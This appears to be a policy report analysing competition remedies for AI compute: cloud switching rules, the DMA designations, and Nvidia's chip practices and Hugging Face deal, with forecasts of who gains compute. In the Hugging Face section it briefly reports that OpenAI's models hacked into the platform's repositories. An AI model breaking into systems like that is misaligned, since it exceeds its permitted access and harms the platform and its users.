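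Microsoft objects that the proposal is too broad and that success is not proof of entrenched power, as EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports. Microsoft had earlier called the inquiry's conclusions on licensing out of date. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group to which Google belongs, support the designation. The coalition cites an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the British public sector about £60 million a year. Google would gain customers from cheaper licences, so its support is weak evidence that the designation is justified. The CMA's own comparison of wholesale and retail prices is better evidence.

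Cheaper licences would hardly affect frontier training, because AI labs train their models on Linux, a free operating system, not on Windows Server. The rules on Copilot could matter more to the labs. If British offices could easily use Claude or ChatGPT inside Microsoft's programs, Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have a great deal of compute, might earn more money to spend on it.

### The EU Data Act

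The EU's Data Act sets binding rules on switching cloud providers. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, and it covers almost every kind of cloud company with customers in the EU, wherever the company is based. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible.

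Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge a departing customer no more than the provider's own cost of the move. After that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for egress. If a customer keeps the old provider and uses another alongside it, the old provider can still charge for transfers at cost. Amazon's and Microsoft's British commitments largely copy these terms, with a longer period for free transfers.

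The Act also deals with technical barriers. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help customers get their applications working at a comparable level on the new service. Providers of platforms and finished software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. But providers do not have to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets, so a customer who relied on a feature that only Amazon offers may still have to rebuild it.

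The ban on switching charges does not apply to a service built mainly for one customer and not sold broadly from the provider's catalogue. A supercomputer that a cloud company designs for one AI lab might be exempt. Services that customers use only for testing, for a limited time, are exempt from all the switching rules.

The Act's definition of a switching charge also leaves out early-termination penalties. A customer can give two months' notice on a five-year contract and move its data for free, but may still owe a large sum for leaving early. This makes no difference to a business that pays by the month, but it could remove most of the benefit of the switching rules for a lab that has reserved computing power for a long period.

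In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The proposal would loosen the switching rules for customised services under older contracts and for services from smaller providers, and would let such providers include early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. It would keep the ban on switching charges. The looser rules would not cover infrastructure services, so companies that rent out chips would get no new exemption.

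Another gap in the Act, according to Kirkwood, is that it does not stop a cloud company from bundling many connected services. A customer may be able to move its data for free but lose discounts or useful links between products. The Commission has turned to the Digital Markets Act for stronger powers over the largest providers.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A company normally qualifies if it has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, as well as at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

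Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the financial threshold, but cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, and the individual users behind each contract are hard to count. Kirkwood explains that the Commission therefore used a qualitative test, which lets it designate a company below the thresholds if an investigation shows that the company has a significant effect on the EU market, provides an important gateway and has an entrenched position.

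The European Commission opened its investigations in November 2025, about a year before the designations. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that the two companies were the largest cloud providers in the EU and had held leading positions for nearly two decades. It also says that their proprietary features made it hard to leave and that their investments in AI services were strengthening their position. The companies have six months to comply, until early June 2027.

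Some of the Act's duties suit cloud services fairly well:

- A gatekeeper must let users switch between the applications they reach through its service, which Kirkwood thinks could help to separate software from the cloud it runs on.
- Users can demand continuous access to their data, free of charge.
- A gatekeeper may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them.
- It may not set disproportionate conditions for ending the service.

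The rule on customers' data could protect an AI developer whose cloud provider also builds models. It would protect the French lab Mistral more clearly than an American lab, because the Act covers business users established in the EU. The rule applies to data from the use of the cloud service, so it might not cover what a cloud company learns about a lab by investing in it.

Other duties fit cloud computing badly because the EU's legislators had consumer platforms in mind. Rules about search rankings, app stores, default browsers and messaging have little to do with renting servers. The Act also gives different rights to "business users", who use a platform to serve their own customers, and "end users", who do not. A bank that runs both its payroll and its customer app on Azure is arguably both, though.

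None of the duties directly limits the price of computing power, the size of a spending commitment or the cost of Microsoft's licences elsewhere. A third investigation is examining whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. Slaughter and May, another law firm, puts the target for completing that investigation at 18 months from November 2025, or May 2027. The Commission could then update the duties.

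Amazon and Microsoft can challenge their designations in the EU's General Court, but they would still have to comply unless the court suspended the decision. The court refused to suspend the designation of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in February 2024 and rejected the company's main challenge five months later.

The designations leave out Google. That is easy to defend if the aim is to protect ordinary cloud customers, since Google's share of the European market is much smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's. However, Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) called it ironic that Google had complained to the British inquiry while growing faster than either Amazon or Microsoft. The omission is harder to defend as a policy on AI compute, because Google owns about twice as many AI chips as Amazon. A future rule on rented AI chips would need its own test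 for which companies it covered.

### The cost of moving an AI lab

Egress fees matter little at the frontier. Suppose Birch, the imaginary lab that rents chips from Halden, wants to move 10 petabytes of data to another cloud. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so at an assumed $0.05 per gigabyte, Birch would pay 10 million × $0.05 = $500,000 in egress fees.

Real prices usually fall as the volume rises. Amazon's 2025 list price for sending data from its main American region to the internet was $0.09 per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes in a month, $0.085 for the next 40, $0.07 for the next 100 and $0.05 after that. Moving all the data in one month would cost:

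$$10{,}000(0.09) + 40{,}000(0.085) + 100{,}000(0.07) + 9{,}850{,}000(0.05) = \$503{,}800$$

A British customer leaving Amazon or Microsoft would now pay no fee. Even the full list-price fee is only about 0.05 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, Dario Amodei's rough figure for 2024, and 0.01 per cent of the cost of a $5 billion one.

Birch's contract is a much larger obstacle. Suppose it runs for five years at $4 billion a year, and Birch wants to leave after two.

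| Item | Cost to Birch |
|---|---|
| Egress fee at 2025 list prices | $0.5 million |
| Egress fee under the British commitments | Nothing |
| One day of paying for chips it cannot use | $11 million |
| Remaining three years of the contract | $12 billion |

If technical problems kept Birch's chips idle for one day during the move, the delay would cost over 20 times as much as the egress fee. If Halden could insist on full payment for the remaining three years, Birch would owe more than 20,000 times the fee. Halden might accept less when chips are scarce, because it could rent Birch's chips to another customer, but Birch would then struggle to find enough chips at another cloud.

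Birch would also have to adapt its software if the new cloud used different chips. Code tuned for Nvidia's processors needs further work to run equally well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Rules about data formats and login systems do not address this.

Transfer fees can matter more to a small AI company, such as one that stores 100 terabytes of images with Amazon and wants to spend $100,000 on a few weeks of training at a neocloud. At the 2025 list prices, copying the images would cost $7,800, nearly 8 per cent of its training budget, and it might have to pay again for each new version of the data. It may not qualify for a free transfer because it is not leaving Amazon. But a right to transfers at cost would make it easier to keep the data in one place and rent chips wherever they were cheapest.

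Switching rules therefore mostly help ordinary businesses, small AI developers and the smaller clouds competing to serve them. Neoclouds will benefit more if Amazon and Microsoft extend their direct links beyond the largest providers, as both have said they will consider doing. The rules could make the cloud market more competitive without giving anyone the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model.

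Large labs such as OpenAI already used several clouds before most of these rules took effect. Their scarce resource was reserved access to future chips, which free data transfers do not provide.

A switching rule for frontier compute would have to deal with those capacity reservations. It could cap the penalty for leaving a contract early, or give labs a right to sublet reserved capacity they no longer needed. Subletting is more promising because the supplier would still get paid, and so would keep more of its incentive to build. It would also let a newcomer rent a large block of chips without waiting years for a data centre. The supplier would need to know who was using the chips. The British commitments and the EU's rules contain neither measure, and they don't increase the supply of chips.

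## Enforcing competition law on AI chip suppliers

Free data transfers are little use to a lab if no cloud provider has spare chips, and Nvidia decides who gets most of the new ones. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was 75 per cent. High prices are legal, so enforcers would have to show that Nvidia also excludes rivals.

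### Where Nvidia's power comes from

Part of Nvidia's market power comes from chips that perform well. The harder questions for competition law concern its software, its networking and how it allocates chips during shortages.

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Many AI programs depend on its libraries of ready-made code for common calculations. AMD offers its own equivalents, but a lab that switches to them has to retest its programs and rewrite any code it had tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia could face antitrust charges in France* quotes a 2024 opinion in which the French competition authority worried about AI developers' dependence on CUDA, which it called the only such software fully compatible with the GPUs they need.

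A training run spreads its calculations over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia became a major supplier of networking equipment in 2020, when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox for $6.9 billion. Customers may prefer to buy chips and networking together from Nvidia because it has tested them as one system. A company that makes only networking equipment cannot match that offer.

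In a shortage, Nvidia can also reward a customer by delivering early. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Nvidia's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which relays Reuters' reporting in Chinese, says the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If it did, a cloud company might buy networking equipment it didn't want to avoid waiting for GPUs.

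Nvidia's financial commitments give it further influence over who builds data centres. Hudson Labs' *NVIDIA Q2 2027 earnings* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on data centres for OpenAI. Nvidia has also promised to buy computing capacity that some smaller cloud companies cannot sell. These commitments help the hyperscalers' competitors borrow and build, but also make them more dependent on Nvidia.

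### The Hugging Face purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share AI models that anyone can download. Nvidia's announcement gives the price as $12.9303 billion and says that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. The Next Web (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. A buyer might pay that much because it expects the platform to increase its chip sales or because it expects the platform itself to grow, and the price alone doesn't show which.

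Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the Justice Department wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could do this without removing anyone's models, by making its own chips the default choice, ranking models tuned for them higher in search results, or fixing bugs on AMD chips last. It might also learn which companies were trying out rival hardware.

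Nvidia has promised that developers will remain free to choose their models, clouds and chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required". This does not clearly rule out defaults or rankings that favour Nvidia. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes such subtle steering as the main debate about the deal. An authority that wanted to rely on the promise could make it binding, add duties on rankings and technical support, and appoint someone to check compliance.

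There is also a case for the purchase. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thinks Hugging Face probably needs a richer owner to grow. Such an owner could also pay for better security, which the platform needs after OpenAI's models hacked into its repositories in the summer of 2026. Nvidia could not easily keep developers from leaving, because they can publish the same files elsewhere. The leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't depend on Hugging Face.

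The concentration index would do little to help the Justice Department block the deal, because Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things. The department would instead need evidence that Nvidia could steer developers and would profit from doing so. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that, by 29 October, the department had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

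### Whether the EU may review small deals

Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million (roughly €130 million), so it would fall below the EU's usual €250 million threshold for merger review even if all its customers were in the EU. An alternative test lowers the threshold to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face would need to earn more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to meet the lower threshold.

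Both tests use sales, which are a poor measure of the importance of a platform that gives away most of its services. Germany can also review a purchase worth more than €400 million if the target does substantial business there.

The European Commission can also review deals that member states refer to it under Article 22 of the EU's merger rules, but Nvidia is challenging this power in court. One purpose of Article 22 is to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up before it can become a serious competitor. In September 2024, the EU's highest court limited the power in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, ruling that a country could not refer a deal it had no power to review itself.

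Italy's competition authority does have such a power, and can "call in" a deal below the normal thresholds if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It called in Nvidia's $700 million deal to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, and then referred it to the European Commission. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that this was the first referral the Commission accepted after the Illumina ruling. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia sued anyway in January 2025.

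In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025), Nvidia argues that Italy's power is so loosely defined that a referral based on it breaks the Illumina ruling, and that Italy made its request too late. The first argument has some force because, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* points out, companies cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a small deal. The Commission can reply that Italy was using a power granted by its own parliament, and that no such power existed in the Illumina case.

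The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, according to a report that Bologa cites. Nvidia will keep Run:ai whatever the court decides. If the Commission wins, Italy or another country with similar powers could refer the Hugging Face deal to it. If Nvidia wins, the Commission would probably need a referral from a country whose ordinary merger rules covered the deal, such as Germany.

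European authorities could also act after the purchase. Julien Neto, a senior official at the French authority, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that antitrust law could apply to some harmful acquisitions already completed (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). But separating two companies that have merged their staff and software is much harder than stopping the deal.

### Other inquiries into chip suppliers

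| Authority | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales methods | Investigation continuing, with no public charges |
| European Commission | Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face neutral | Scrutiny, but no formal review announced |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in graphics chips | "Nearing the end" in July 2026 |
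| China's market regulator | Nvidia's compliance with its Mellanox conditions | Preliminary finding of a breach, then a promise to end the case |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Arm's licensing and its own chips | Reported investigation, with no public charges |

The Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden and covers much more than Hugging Face. Stan reports that officials are examining whether Nvidia designed a $20 billion deal with Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection. Companies could easily avoid merger law if it ignored such deals.

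French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly three years later, the competition authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, would give no date for a decision. Limited resources may be one reason. Berkani told a parliamentary inquiry that the authority had little more than 120 people working on investigations and had lost five posts in two years. He also said it could order a break-up, but only if it met an extremely high standard of proof.

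China's case against Nvidia went further and then became part of a trade deal. China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on conditions that included a ban on bundling, according to Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, which exposed the company to a fine of up to 10 per cent of a year's revenue. Two months later the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. An American official told SupplyChainBrain that these included the Nvidia investigation.

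Some of China's conditions had little to do with competition. AP's *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports testimony that Nvidia won approval to buy an Israeli company, presumably Mellanox, by accepting confidential terms that prevented it from moving the company's technology to the United States. The ban on bundling is still a useful precedent, apart from the way China enforced it.

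Arm, a British company, licenses designs for central processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs in data centres. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build processors on its designs. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of those designs now that it also competes in data-centre chips. Arm could offer worse terms to customers that compete with it, much as a cloud company could to a rival lab.

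### Nvidia's defence and the rival chips

Nvidia responded to the Chinese investigation by saying that it "competes on merit", according to Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025). The best evidence for this is that several large companies have found alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains Gemini on the TPUs it designs with Broadcom. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips. AMD has contracts worth billions of dollars with labs and cloud companies, including one that gives OpenAI a right to AMD shares. Nvidia's CUDA software is therefore not essential for training a frontier model.

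But while these alternatives make Nvidia's defence strong when the buyer is a lab the size of Anthropic, the defence is weaker for almost all other buyers. Google and Amazon mainly use their chips themselves or rent them out through their own clouds. A neocloud that wants to own its hardware therefore has fewer choices, and a small developer may not have the engineers to adapt its code. Nvidia's gross margin also rose from 72.5 to 75 per cent in the year to July 2026, so its rivals have not yet forced it to accept lower margins.

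### What the remedies would do to supply

Breaking a chip supplier's monopoly power may not quickly increase the supply of AI chips, as it would in the textbook case where a monopolist restricts output to keep its price high. TSMC manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so when its factories are full, an extra AMD chip can mean one fewer for Nvidia. If Nvidia had to cut its prices, customers would save money but the factories would produce no more chips.

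Nvidia also does not seem to be holding back production. S&P Global (2026) expects Nvidia's revenue to grow by about 70 per cent in the financial year ending January 2028. Higher prices could account for some of that, but growth on that scale almost certainly requires many more chips.

**Blocking acquisitions.** Stopping the Hugging Face deal would protect a neutral platform but wouldn't change the number of chips. Acquisitions of chip designers matter more for supply. The FTC sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, and Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later. Groq is an even better example because GlobalFoundries, not TSMC, made its first chips. An independent Groq could therefore have added computing power without taking factory space from Nvidia, although its chips were for running models, not training them.

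A ban on tied sales would require Nvidia to sell GPUs, networking and other processors separately, and would stop it from making deliveries of one depend on orders for another. Berkani gave the French inquiry the example of the only maker of high-quality microphones forcing customers to buy its inferior components too. A ban would help rival networking companies, and some GPUs would go to different customers. It would be hard to enforce in a shortage, since a salesperson can hint at faster delivery without putting anything in writing. Investigators would need to compare what customers ordered with how long each waited.

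A regulator could require Nvidia to allocate chips fairly by filling the same proportion of every order. If Nvidia had 900,000 chips to sell and three customers ordered 1.5 million between them, each customer would receive 60% of its order.

| Customer | Chips needed | Chips received if all orders are honest | Chips received if cloud A doubles its order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 600,000 | 360,000 | 514,000 |
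| Cloud B | 600,000 | 360,000 | 257,000 |
| Neocloud | 300,000 | 180,000 | 129,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

Cloud A gains 154,000 chips by exaggerating, so the others would soon exaggerate too. Binding, prepaid orders would discourage this but favour the richest customers. Allocating chips according to past purchases would preserve the hyperscalers' lead.

The regulator could instead reserve a tenth of the supply for new customers. If 30 start-ups shared those 90,000 chips equally, each would get 3,000, which is useful for specialised models but far too few for a frontier one. If a single newcomer got them all, it might have enough to join the frontier race, even though total supply would be the same.

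Opening Nvidia's software layer is the remedy with the best chance of increasing chip supply, but it would do so slowly. A regulator could require Nvidia to document CUDA's interfaces and let other companies build software that runs CUDA programs on non-Nvidia chips. Buyers could then switch to chips from AMD or a start-up without rewriting as much code. Over several years, demand for those chips could justify new production at Samsung or Intel, adding to TSMC's output. The order would have to leave Nvidia some incentive to improve CUDA, and translated programs might run more slowly. Coding agents may reduce the need for such an order, as they may for cloud switching rules.

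## Predicting who gains and loses computing power from each remedy

A remedy can change how many organisations own frontier compute without changing how many labs train frontier models, or the other way round, so a forecast needs separate counts of owners and labs.

Both counts need a minimum size to exclude universities with only a few GPUs. A reasonable minimum for the end of 2025 is 500,000 H100-equivalents, because SpaceX's AI division, the smallest of the five best-supplied labs, was using about 600,000. The minimum also has to rise each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate the equivalent minimum for the end of 2026 would be 1.5 million.

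### Four questions to ask of a remedy

1. Does it divide existing compute among more organisations?
2. Does it add new compute?
3. Does it lower the price of access?
4. Does it only change who profits?

Predicting how a remedy would divide computing power requires listing who can decide how each block of chips is used, before and after the remedy. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX still owns the chips, but Anthropic now decides how to use most of them.

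A remedy adds compute only if it leads someone to build capacity that nobody would otherwise have built, so a new contract for an existing data centre adds none. Adding capacity usually requires easing whatever limits construction, such as a shortage of factory space for chips or electricity for data centres.

AI models can get cheaper while compute gets more expensive. An OECD index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). But Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026. Cheaper models help companies that build applications, but labs need chips. If every chip is already in use, some customers will still have to wait even if rental prices fall.

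Some changes directly affect only money. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive 20 per cent of the revenue when Microsoft ran OpenAI's models and sold access to them, but it has received nothing from those sales since April 2026. That change did not itself give either company more chips. Profits eventually pay for chips, so a forecast should treat such a change as a slow and uncertain influence on who has compute.

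### Forecasts for each remedy

The table gives rough forecasts for about three years after a remedy takes effect, compared with having no remedy.

| Remedy | Divides existing compute? | Adds compute? | Makes access cheaper? | Only changes who profits? | Compute owners | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation: sell the cloud | Yes | No | Perhaps, for outside labs | No | One to three more | No change |
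| Separation: spin off the lab | Yes, if its leases are long | No | No | No | No change | One fewer to one more |
| Ban on exclusive deals | As old contracts end | A little | For large labs | No | No change | No change, or one more |
| Cloud switching rules | No | No | For small customers | Mostly | No change | No change |
| Chips: ban on tied sales | Slightly | No | Slightly | Mostly | No change | No change |
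| Chips: open CUDA | No | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly | No | No change, or one more | No change, or one more |
| Chips: reserve supply for one newcomer | New chips only | No | For the newcomer | No | One more | One more |

Selling the cloud businesses would add the most owners of computing power. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so a sale could divide its 5 million H100-equivalents into two blocks of roughly 2.5 million, each as large as Amazon's total. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute would then fall from 71 per cent to about 66 per cent. Amazon and Microsoft could also each be split into two large owners, but only if they kept plenty of data centres for themselves. None of these sales would create a new AI lab, because the existing labs would stay with one half or the other.

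The forecast for a ban on exclusive deals is based on OpenAI's experience with Microsoft. If the ban produced an extra lab, that lab might well be a cloud company that had been another lab's partner rather than a start-up.

Reserving chips is the only remedy in the table that would directly create a lab, because the regulator would choose a company to receive enough chips for one. The company would still need enough money, staff and electricity to use them.

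Predicting a remedy's effects also requires a forecast of who would gain or lose computing power without it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. It did so with Elon Musk's money and without help from a competition authority. If another billionaire funded a similar rise a year after a remedy, the remedy would explain little of it.

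### Barriers that no remedy removes

Most of the forecasts show little change in the number of labs because access to compute is only one of the obstacles new labs face. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (September 2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, partly because training costs are high and early leaders secure scarce chips, data and researchers. They expected intense competition in less capable models, where costs are lower.

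A 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, looks at five conditions:

- **Similar products.** Models are fairly interchangeable today, according to *Up the Stack*, which expects customers to find switching harder as labs sell more complete applications.
- **Economies of scale.** These are strong, because a lab can spread the cost of training over every customer.
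- **Economies of scope.** These are also strong, since one model can write software and summarise contracts.
- **Sunk costs.** A lab cannot recover what it spent on a failed training run, although it can reuse the chips.
- **Network effects.** These are weak, because one person's use of Claude does little to make it more useful to anyone else.

The RAND study also predicts that integration between labs and compute owners will raise barriers to entry. Separation could lower those barriers, but it would not affect the five conditions.

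The market has become more crowded since 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024, but the frontier had moved by then. In 2026 Goldstein and Salib counted three companies at the frontier, "maybe three and a half", and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three main companies selling model access to businesses. Those three, Meta and SpaceX are the five labs with very large amounts of compute.

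Many more developers are close behind the leaders, and they need far less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using more than that, yet Chinese labs such as DeepSeek release models not far behind the best.

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did. These estimates include only the share of the chips' price that corresponds to the part of their working life the run uses. If a run uses chips for three months of a four-year life and its hardware cost is $500 million, it needs $8 billion worth of chips. A newcomer has to buy those chips or persuade somebody to rent them out for a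 few months.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research.

This weakens one of Goldstein and Salib's arguments against natural monopoly. They compare OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion with costs of perhaps $1 billion for training and about $5 billion for serving customers. If final training runs again accounted for a tenth of research compute, research would have cost $10 billion, bringing total costs to $15 billion, more than the revenue. This estimate is rough because the one-tenth figure comes from a single company in a single year. It also does not apply to followers, who can skip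 most of the failed experiments.

**Economies of scale.** A little arithmetic shows how these costs limit the number of labs. If frontier labs together earn $M$ a year after paying to serve their customers, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $F$, then the number of equal-sized labs that can break even is at most

$$n = \frac{M}{F}$$

With $60 billion to share and a cost, $F$, of $15 billion each, there is room for four labs. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing the leading models that Epoch AI studied in 2024. If the share is 60 per cent, a remedy that makes compute 20 per cent cheaper lowers $F$ to $13.2 billion, which still leaves room for only four labs. Compute would have to become a third cheaper to make room for a fifth.

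Korinek and Vipra describe the same limit as a race between costs and markets. If $F$ tripled while $M$ doubled, the number of labs would fall from four to two. If $M$ grew faster, more could survive. Investors can keep extra labs running at a loss for years, as they are doing now, so the formula predicts the number of labs better at the end of a boom than in the middle of one.

OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Energy was only 2 to 6 per cent of development costs in the 2024 study, so a newcomer's difficulty is finding sites with enough electricity, not paying for it, and that would be the same under any of the remedies.

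**Talent.** Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs in the same study. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, as Korinek and Vipra note, so newcomers often have to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Better access to chips would help newcomers recruit, but training more experts takes years.

Korinek and Vipra add that a lab with better internal models can use them to write code and build the next model faster, an advantage that may grow. Mandatory sharing of research would reduce that lead, but it would also spread methods that might be dangerous. None of the four families of remedies requires such sharing.

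### Whether dispersed control is safer

Some people would welcome more owners of chips, data centres and models for safety reasons, even if the number of labs stayed the same. A company that controls all three can go ahead with a dangerous project without anyone else's agreement. If it has to buy from independent suppliers, one of them can refuse to sell.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* illustrates this argument with an imaginary industry in which a different company handles each of five stages: making the GPUs, writing the operating systems, collecting the data, training the base models and fine-tuning them. Any of the five could make further development harder if it became alarmed. But the argument depends on each stage having only one company. If there were three cloud companies, a lab refused by one could go to another.

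The effect is large. Suppose each company has an independent probability $q$ of refusing a reckless project, there are $n$ competing companies at each of $k$ stages, and the project needs one willing company at every stage. The probability that somebody blocks it is

$$1-(1-q^n)^k$$

With $q$ at 50 per cent, the results are:

| Companies at each stage | One stage | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 97% |
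| Three | 12.5% | 49% |

Five stages with three companies each are about as likely to block the project as a single company that controls everything, so having separate stages no longer helps. Real companies do not decide independently, since they face similar laws and commercial pressures, and AI Impacts itself thinks that a single supplier could probably only slow development. But SpaceX rented its data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which suggests that refusals will be rare when a customer can pay billions.

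AI Impacts concludes that when a technology is potentially catastrophic, competitors should merge and suppliers should be separate from their customers. Competition law generally takes the opposite approach, treating mergers between competitors more strictly than mergers between suppliers and customers.

Another objection is that if one careless lab can cause a disaster, spreading control among more labs gives more of them the chance to do so. Suppose each lab has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless enough to cause serious harm. With three labs, the chance that at least one is that reckless is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14 per cent. It rises to 23 per cent with five labs and 26 per cent with six. This assumes that competition does not change how each lab behaves, but more competitors might make every lab less careful.

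The objection is convincing for harms that one lab can cause alone, such as losing control of a model or releasing one that helps someone make a weapon, but much weaker for harms that require one company to dominate. Korinek and Vipra worry that whoever controlled AI able to do any cognitive work would gain unprecedented economic and political power. A sixth lab makes that less likely, because no company can dictate to the others if they have comparable systems. Vipra and Korinek also warn that if much of the economy ran on one model, a single flaw could cause failures everywhere at once.

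A remedy that adds labs reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk of an accident or misuse. There is a better case that a remedy improves safety if it separates stages without adding companies to any of them. Spinning off a lab comes closest to this, because the new lab would need another company's chips and the number of frontier labs might not change. However, a ban on exclusive deals would make it easier for that lab to find another supplier if the first one refused, so the two remedies partly work against each other.

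### Splitting DeepMind from Google

Google DeepMind is the most obvious candidate for a spin-off, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether that would reduce the risk. Some expect that the lab would slow down without Google's money and chips, and that its managers would be freer to act cautiously. Others expect that an independent DeepMind would rush products to market because it would have to support itself financially.

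DeepMind would certainly lose some security. OpenAI's spending gives an idea of what it would cost to rent DeepMind's estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the range is 1 million to 2.5 million). OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its compute grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Taking the simple average of those two figures, the price per H100-equivalent was

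$$\frac{\$16\text{ billion}}{1.05\text{ million}} \approx \$15{,}000\text{ a year}$$

At that price, DeepMind's compute would cost about $24 billion a year, or $32 billion after the 30 per cent rise in GPU rents. Because DeepMind's usage is uncertain, the $24 billion figure could be anywhere from $15 billion to $38 billion. Google pays for this compute today, but it can use advertising profits to do so, and DeepMind does not have to persuade a supplier to renew a contract.

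An independent lab can raise such sums if it has enough customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The terms of the split would therefore matter a great deal. If DeepMind took the Gemini app and the business of selling Gemini to companies, it would have revenue from the start. If Google kept both, DeepMind would begin as a research laboratory with enormous computing costs and no revenue from either.

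If DeepMind were separated from Google, it would find it hard to leave Google's data centres. About three-quarters of Google's compute is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. DeepMind's software is presumably tuned for those chips, and moving to Nvidia's would take time. For the first few years, Google could probably decide how quickly its former lab grew.

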